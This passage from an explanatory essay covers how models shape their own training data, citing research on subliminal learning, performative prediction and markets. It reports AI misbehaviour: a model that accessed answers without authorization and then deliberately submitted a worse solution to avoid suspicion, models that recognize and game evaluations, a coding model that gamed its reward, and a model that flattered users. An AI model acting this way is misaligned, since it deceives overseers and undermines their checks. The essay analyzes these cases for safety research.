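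A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the internal numbers of a model from which both teacher and student start, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's numbers by a small amount $\Delta$. The student now takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to imitate the teacher's output on some input. If the matrix $J$ describes how that output responds to changes in the internal numbers, the step moves the student by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction has the sign of

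$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any input, even one that has nothing to do with cats, moves the student closer to the teacher, or at least no further away. Removing suspicious inputs doesn't prevent this, because the inequality holds for each input that remains.

The calculation assumes small changes and a student that copies the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas the students in these experiments learn from samples of text. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same original model. If they don't, the same change $\Delta$ no longer has the same effect in the student, and the argument fails.

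For that reason, the medical questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to train Google's Gemma in the automated training experiment described earlier are unlikely to carry a hidden trait of this kind. The risk is greater when a laboratory uses one version of its model to write training data for the next version, and both start from the same base. A reviewer could read every line of that data without finding the trait.

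*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, the effect would be limited to models trained this way, though many developers use LoRA because it is cheap. It is unclear whether this explanation applies to OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the training method behind its fine-tuning service.

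Even a reviewer who knows the teacher's trait may test the student for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Students at first shifted towards the whole group of related colours. Later in training, a related colour could overtake the one the teacher preferred. For example, red and scarlet overtook vermilion when the teacher preferred vermilion. If bad traits transfer the same way, a developer who removes one from a teacher and checks the student for that trait alone could miss a related one.

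### From laboratory models to released ones

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately altered, or versions from partway through training. The experiments show that training can produce such traits, but not how common the traits are in the models people use.

The evidence on released models is thinner. According to Hu and colleagues, the documents developers publish with recent leading models show that these models reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, since a model can recognize that a grader exists and ignore what it rewards. In a more worrying case from Anthropic, Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a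 deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of routine tests in which GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its actions might become training data and reinforce similar behaviour in later models. Nobody had asked it to consider this, and the tests didn't mention training. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them, by behaving well only while training could still change it.

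None of this shows that released models generally pursue hidden goals. Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but remained very worried about future ones. The o3 results are one reason to take that worry seriously, since developers keep using more reinforcement learning.

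### Examining a model before release

The company can test a finished model before installing it, just as it can test a routing program. If the delivery assistant tells simulated drivers to mark parcels as delivered too early, the company can reject it before any customer loses a parcel.

The difficulty is that a model can recognize a test. Suppose that 10% of the assistants a pipeline produces are reward-seeking, and that these always pass because they recognize what the test rewards. Honest assistants pass 95% of the time. Among the assistants that pass, the share of reward-seeking ones is

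$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 10.5\%.$$

The test has made matters very slightly worse. A test that only 20% of reward-seeking assistants could pass would cut their share to about 2.3%. The method used on o3 is meant to achieve this kind of separation by changing what the model believes the grader wants and observing whether its behaviour follows. But Højmark and colleagues found that models can game reward-seeking evaluations too. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

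Developers increasingly use other AI models as auditors, which question a new model across many scenarios. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a recent benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them. They then trained better auditors by having them investigate models with planted behaviours, but their first two scoring schemes taught the auditors to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

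Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, and including models with nothing to hide kept false alarms rare. A small model trained this way matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, which matters because models can more easily recognize an unrealistic audit.

Højmark and colleagues recommend examining versions of a model saved during training as well as the final one. Discovering that o3 had grown more sensitive to the grader required comparing a late version with an earlier one and retraining copies of both. A customer with access only to the finished model can't make this comparison.

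## Feedback from deployed artifacts to the next round of training

Checks before release cover only one round of training and release. Most companies retrain their models periodically, using new data from a world in which the old model was already in use. This feedback loop allows a training system with no network connection and no permission to act to respond to the world and change it.

For example, a model predicts how many minutes the delivery company's stop at a shopping centre will take, and the depot prints the prediction on the driver's schedule. Drivers take longer when they are given more time, so on average the stop takes 10 minutes plus half the scheduled time. Once a month, an employee copies the records onto an isolated computer, which fits a new prediction to them.

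If the first schedule allows no time at all, the stop takes 10 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 10. With 10 minutes on the schedule the drivers take 15, and with 15 they take 17.5. The predictions approach 20, where prediction and outcome agree. If drivers add $b$ minutes for every scheduled minute, the prediction $\theta_k$ after $k$ rounds of retraining follows

$$\theta_{k+1} = 10 + b\,\theta_k, \qquad \theta_k - \theta^* = b^k(\theta_0 - \theta^*), \qquad \theta^* = \frac{10}{1-b}.$$

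When $b$ is 1/2, the prediction's distance from 20 halves every month. If $b$ were 1.2, the predictions would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. A prediction can also reduce the outcome it forecasts, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam. In that case $b$ is negative, and with $b = -1$, retraining makes the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

When $b$ is 1/2, the stop ends up taking twice as long as it did at the start, even though every record is accurate and every month's model fits its data as well as possible. An engineer who checked any one model against its training data would find no fault in it.

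Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that at least one possible forecast would still come true once published, provided the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

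### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to trained models. Their central device is the distribution map, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that appear once that model is in use. Write $\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Retraining on the data that model $\theta_k$ caused then picks a new model $\theta_{k+1}$ with

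$$\text{Risk}(\theta_{k+1},\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)) \le \text{Risk}(\theta',\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)) \quad\text{for every model } \theta'.$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes produces the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it causes is at least as low as any other model's loss would be on the data that model would cause.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

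- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. Formally, the earth mover's distance between $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ is at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. This distance is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
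- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For the shopping-centre stop with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, so the factor is 1/2, as in the calculation above.

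If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and every pupil who gets help graduates while no one else does. If the model predicts 0%, the pupils get help and graduate, so the next model predicts 100%. The school then withdraws the help, the pupils fail, and the model after that predicts 0% again.

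None of these quantities depends on whether the training computer is online. Isolation can reduce how often the world changes, since a company that trains at length between releases deploys fewer models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this "lazy" deployment with releasing a new model after every update. Under the same conditions, both methods approach the same stable model. Lazy deployment can do so in fewer releases but needs more data.

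### Predictions that make outcomes easier to predict

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. We can see why by adding numbers to a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. The delivery company predicts whether customers will be at home and sends them the prediction. In one group, 70% of customers would be at home if the message gave a 50% chance of it. For every 10 percentage points the prediction rises above 50%, enough customers rearrange their morning to raise the share at home by 2 points.

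Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, and 75% of these customers are then at home. The average squared error is 0.1875. If the company instead told them the chance was 83.3%, about 76.7% would be at home. The prediction would be nearly 7 points too high, but the error would fall to 0.1833, because customers whose behaviour is more uniform are easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering the error. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ its replacement, then

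$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

Moving the prediction from 75% to 83.3% raises the error to 0.1944 for customers as they currently behave. The change in their behaviour then lowers the error by 0.0111, which more than offsets the increase.

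Ordinary retraining would never find the 83.3% message, because 75% is the better prediction on records collected under the 75% message. To find it, the company would have to send different messages to different customers and compare the resulting errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore say that a stable model can resemble an echo chamber, since the data it produces never contradict it. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. Without such conditions, a stable model can have the highest error of any model.

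### Stability by mixing models

For several years, most stability guarantees assumed that people respond weakly and smoothly to predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed that assumption by letting the company choose at random among its past models.

Their result concerns "no-regret" algorithms. After $T$ rounds, an algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by $T$, goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing evenly at random among the models such an algorithm produced is stable in expectation up to an error of

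$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T},$$

however people respond. On average, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture caused, so the company has no reason to retrain.

Many common procedures qualify, including retraining on the whole history of records instead of the latest batch. In the school example, the predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approach 1/2 instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The result also covers cases where several companies' models affect the same people, as with competing navigation apps, and cases where the data depend on every model released so far, as when listeners' taste in music reflects years of recommendations.

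Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. The theorem rules out endless retraining, but a model that is stable in their sense can still produce a bad result. In the earlier example, drivers add 1.2 minutes for every scheduled minute. If the software allows no prediction above 100 minutes, retraining raises the prediction to 100 and it stays there. The drivers then take 130 minutes, but no permitted prediction fits better, so the model counts as stable.

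### An outer loop that selects for changed data

In all of these procedures, each training step fits a model to existing data, and no candidate gets credit for data it would cause later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how that can change when developers add an outer loop. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

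The paper distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that affects learning. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a news recommender could make its job easier by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If its training objective counts only the current click, that incentive is present but hidden.

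The outer loop in most of the experiments was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every interval of $T$ steps it does three things:

1. It ranks the learners by their current performance.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned.
3. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to see whether this reveals hidden incentives. Both were simple enough for any learner to discover the trick if its training rewarded it.

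The first is a prediction problem. At every step a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance on the next step. Predicting $c$ for a number with mean zero and variance $v$ gives an expected squared error of $v + c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is the usual variance of the first number and the second has variance 1, the total error per step is

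$$\underbrace{\sigma^2 + 1}_{\text{predict 0 and 0}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25}_{\text{keep predicting 0 and just above 0.5}}.$$

The bad prediction adds about 0.25 to the error at each step and reduces the error at the next step by $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learner that keeps making this prediction lowers its error from 2 to 1.25.

An ordinary training step can't discover this. The slope of the current error with respect to $c$ is $2c$, so each step pushes the second prediction back towards zero. But the outer loop compares learners whose data already reflect their earlier predictions. A learner that has been predicting above 0.5 has a first number that is easy to predict and therefore a low error, so the outer loop copies it. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners without the outer loop passed the test, but large populations with it often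 failed, even though the task and scoring were the same.

### Cooperating with one's next move

In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. Constant cooperation averages 0 per step, while constant defection averages −1/2. But the training counts only immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates is giving up immediate reward to increase its future reward, which Krueger and colleagues count as a failure.

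Learners trained only on immediate reward passed the test. Population-based training caused failures, which were more frequent with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The failures at the shortest interval, one step, need a different explanation, because an outer loop that selects after every step has no longer a time horizon than the training inside it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step, so it probably has the higher reward that follows cooperation. A learner that switches to defecting does well once and gets copied, but on the next step its own defection puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

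Two further experiments supported this account. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. A longer view was thus enough to cause the failure. Then they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the better one. If a learner's move matches its previous one with probability $q$, whichever move it makes, the averages it sees are

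$$\text{defect: } \tfrac12 - q, \qquad \text{cooperate: } q - 1.$$

Cooperation looks better whenever $q$ exceeds 3/4, even though defecting always pays more at the time.

In 10 of 30 runs the Q-learners cooperated most of the time, and some kept doing so for 50,000 steps. The learners always defected unless they started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state of cooperation. The Q-learning result shows that a learner can pick up a long-term strategy by misreading its own records, but it gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

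### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The system learned to predict which article a reader would click and put one article at the top of the page. Readers became more interested in its topic, and those who already liked the article became more likely to return than those who didn't. So the system could become more accurate by understanding its readers, by changing their interests, or by ending up with a more uniform audience.

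The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, from matched random starts. This outer loop selected for accuracy every ten steps. It made the learners accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

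Faster learning could explain some of that, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, and caused less below that level. An outer loop that seems harmless with a weak predictor may therefore become harmful as the predictor improves.

The simulation shows that selecting among learners can increase an existing influence on readers, though this happened only when readers came and went faster than their interests changed. The simulation is crude, and the influence was built into it, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly real news services change their readers.

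### Rotating learners among environments

The paper's proposed remedy is context swapping. Developers run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices reward now to improve its surroundings, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the learner that made the sacrifice. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy during that time.

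In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to about the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, in which up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping also kept every Q-learner from cooperating most of the time.

Context swapping failed in the news simulation. It had no clear effect on the shift when population-based training was used, and mainly slowed learning when it wasn't. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies become less alike as their audiences change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. The delivery company would have the same problem if it rotated its models between a city depot and a rural one. Nobody appears to have published a test of context swapping on a deployed system, where the groups of users would differ from the start.

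### Products that train on their users' reactions

Real products provide evidence on the broader question of what happens when user reactions flow back into training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages. Meta first trained a model on a million past examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. The chatbot had no contact with users during this training. Afterwards, the researchers randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

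| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

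Training here clearly selected for an effect on users, namely getting them to press a button. Because it scored one reply at a time and gave no credit for later conversations, it did not select for changing what users are like, and the experiment did not measure whether they changed. The hearts were also rare, rising from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13% in the most successful version.

Some companies retrain on feedback from deployment much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model and can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests. In user trials comparing versions, the new versions' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

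The same loop taught the model to control which of its failures counted. At first, Cursor threw out training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to another program. Valid attempts at hard tasks often brought a penalty but invalid commands never did, so training reinforced invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. The model improved its score by changing its own future training data, and this needed no outer loop. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward.

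Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating easier to catch, because users who need working code complain, whereas a simulator only reports a higher score. This argument is persuasive for faults like broken commands but weaker for faults that users enjoy. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also prefers direct user feedback to a learned model of it, arguing that such a model is easier to exploit. Its video recommender raised watch time by 0.610% when trained on user feedback and by 0.537% with the learned model. Neither figure shows whether the system found better videos or made people want to watch more.

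### Release decisions as an outer loop

People can also act as the outer loop. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. Some expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, which compares versions on different users, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

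The ratings affected the result twice, first in training and again when managers decided whether to release the model. Removing them from the training reward would not have removed their influence on the release decision. According to New York Times reporting summarized in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

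None of this establishes that the process selected for lasting changes in users, who may already have liked praise. The April update also can't explain everything that users experienced. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had.

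OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A longer-term measure should penalize flattery that users soon tire of, but it also rewards anything that makes users more dependent on the product, which a score for a single reply cannot do. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) similarly argues that a recommender trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones it can satisfy more easily.

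### Telling selected influence from a side effect

A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the pipeline would have ranked a model lower if the model had not influenced its data. For the 75% message about customers being at home, the answer is no, because retraining chose it for its fit to existing records and its influence on customers was a side effect. If the company had tried several messages and kept the one with the lowest error, it would have chosen 83.3% *because* of its influence on customers. Both methods could use the same isolated computer and the same measure of error.

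It therefore helps to find every point where the pipeline compares candidates. A candidate can't score better by changing people if all candidates are scored on the same fixed records, but it can if each is scored on the results of its own deployment, and more so the longer those results accumulate. Cursor's broken commands show that designers also have to check which records the pipeline discards.

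Side effects can do just as much harm. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their care because of that prediction would put them in danger, though nothing in the training favoured that result. More accurate estimates of the treatment's effect would correct the hospital's mistake, whereas an optimizer that gains from influencing people will find more effective ways to do so as it improves.

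To measure either effect, the company needs to know which prediction each person received. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording predictions along with outcomes, and describe how random variation in the predictions can reveal their effect. At the shopping centre, the depot could schedule 12 minutes for some randomly chosen trips and 18 for others. If the drivers take 16 and 19 minutes on average, each extra scheduled minute adds half a minute to the average trip, and the company can work out in advance where retraining will lead.

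The problem is harder for recommenders because users' tastes change over months and for many reasons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes using past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then penalizing shifts outside a range that designers consider safe. The method worked in simulations, but it depends on historical data that may not cover what a new recommender would do.

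Other designs try to remove the reward for influence altogether. Under consequence invariance, for example, training never rewards a prediction for the effects of making it. Even if this worked completely, the side effects would remain, and drivers would still take 20 minutes at the shopping centre. A model with no incentive to change people's preferences also has no incentive to avoid changing them.

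## Trading and pricing algorithms designed offline

The delivery company's schedules mainly affected its own drivers. In a market, programs from many companies affect each other, and each company usually tests only its own. An investment firm often chooses a trading rule by testing candidates on past prices, then connects the best one to an exchange, where it trades without anyone approving each order. Markets therefore provide evidence about both offline design and direct contact, and we can often tell which of the two caused the harm.

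### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past prices. Analysts often summarize the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A higher ratio means more return per unit of risk.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how high a ratio a search can find by luck alone. If a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over $y$ years scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ such strategies therefore has an expected ratio of

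$$\frac{E[M_N]}{\sqrt{y}},$$

where $M_N$ is the best of $N$ standard normal scores, as in the search for routing programs. For 1,000 strategies, $E[M_N]$ is about 3.24. With five years of data, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies should show a ratio of about 3.24/2.24, or 1.45, and its expected future ratio is still zero. To bring the lucky winner down to 1, an analyst would need more than ten years of data, or would have to stop after about 45 strategies.

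The formula assumes that the strategies are independent, that none has any merit, and that returns are normally distributed and unrelated from one period to the next. Real searches violate these assumptions, and so does one of Bailey and colleagues' own examples, in which the strategies are not independent. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in features such as the day of purchase and the holding period. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules and roughly 1.27 for 100. The best rule's ratio was below 1.9 because many of the rules make nearly the same trades.

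The problem is worse when returns depend on past returns. For example, if prices tend to drift back to a long-run level, the rule with the best backtest often profited from a temporary move and loses money when the move reverses. In Bailey and colleagues' simulations of this case, strategies that did better in the backtest did worse afterwards.

Holding back some of the data helps less here than it does with software. A company can generate new delivery days in a simulator, but there is only one history of share prices, and the analyst has usually seen it. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) calls tests on held-back data unreliable for investment strategies. The 2013 paper praises two researchers who avoided the problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to report, six months later, its results on prices that did not exist yet.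 *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that even a strategy that passes every correction for luck can get noticeably different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting programs.

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) cites several studies in which funds and strategies did significantly worse on new data than on the data used to design them, though estimates of the shortfall vary widely. Overfitting probably explains only part of the shortfall, since a real opportunity also shrinks when other traders find it.

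In this case the harm begins in the offline search. Live trading reveals that the backtest was inflated, and a firm that starts with a small sum loses little money finding out. But Bailey and colleagues warn that investors who believe an inflated backtest often borrow too much to exploit it, and the borrowing makes an otherwise disappointing strategy dangerous.

### Many funds with the same portfolio

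A sound strategy can also fail because too many firms use it. Quantitative long/short funds buy shares that their models rate as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. In the week of August 6, 2007, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to be sold quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds then lost money, and some had to sell in turn.

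A simplified calculation shows why no fund could have found this danger by testing its own strategy. Suppose that each fund holds \$8 of shares for every \$1 of its own money and always returns to that ratio. If its shares fall by 1%, the fund has \$7.92 of shares and \$0.92 of its own money, so it must sell \$0.56 worth, or 7% of its original holdings. Suppose also that when one fund sells 1% of its holdings, the price falls by 0.01%. If $n$ funds hold the same shares, an initial fall of 1% grows to

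$$1 + 0.07n + (0.07n)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.07n}\ \text{percent}.$$

With one fund, the 1% fall becomes 1.08%, a barely noticeable difference. With ten, it becomes 3.3%. With 15 or more, the successive falls add up without limit, and the selling stops only when the funds run out of shares or new buyers arrive. A backtest on past prices doesn't reveal $n$, the number of funds.

Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, a single day like that has a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{137}$. The models had clearly left something out, plausibly forced selling by similar funds.

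The evidence for this account is indirect, because Khandani and Lo worked from hedge-fund returns and simulated portfolios instead of the funds' own records. Khandani and Lo (2011) date the main sell-off to the morning of August 6, after a smaller one on August 1. They also simulated a strategy of trading frequently, buying when other investors wanted to sell and selling when they wanted to buy. It was profitable before and after that week but lost heavily during it, which suggests that firms that trade this way withdrew just when the funds needed someone to trade with.

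Offline design led the funds to similar portfolios, which made them vulnerable, and live trading spread the losses. This could have happened without automation, because people running the same portfolios by hand would have faced the same demands from lenders.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. It started in the market for E-Mini contracts, which let investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect themselves against a fall in it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

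Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buyers' orders for E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. A mutual fund company then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
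| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, start to resell them; the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |

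The volume rule made the algorithm sell faster as the market got worse. High-frequency traders hold contracts very briefly, so one contract can change hands many times, and the algorithm treated this repeated trading as a sign that the market could absorb more. If every contract it sold changed hands five times in a minute, selling 1,000 of them would add 5,000 to the volume, and the algorithm would then sell another 450.

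*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found almost no statistically significant change in how they managed their holdings while prices were falling. The accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Their behaviour caused little trouble on calm days, but the paper argues that it worsened the crash, without causing it, because the accounts sold ahead of slower traders as buyers became scarce.

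People dispute how much the large sale was to blame. Many blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, which the official report did not name. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company points out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's volume. But a full day's volume is a poor measure for such a short event. In the 13 minutes before the pause, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the investors building lasting positions bought only about 50,000. Other investors were also selling heavily, so the algorithm accounted for a large part of the selling pressure but not all of it.

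Some firms normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying in one and selling in another. A later paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, presents suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving sellers dependent on the buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares for which it broke down first were also the first to crash.

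The harm here came from fast, direct contact with the market. The volume rule was a bad choice for that afternoon, but no offline search had selected it for a high score. Within the previous year, the same fund company had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with algorithms based on price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes in May.

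### Five seconds without trading

A fall of 12.75 points in about half a second automatically triggered the exchange's pause, according to Duffy (2010), who testified for the exchange's owner, CME Group. CME Group also reported that the price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. According to the official report, the pause partly relieved the selling pressure and gave buyers time to return.

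One recovery is not enough to prove that the pause caused it, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The timing is still striking, because the algorithm had completed less than half of its sale when the price began to recover, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts as the price rose.

A different kind of pause made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. This protected each firm, but when many stopped at once, sellers found almost no buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for \$100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody expected to be filled. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

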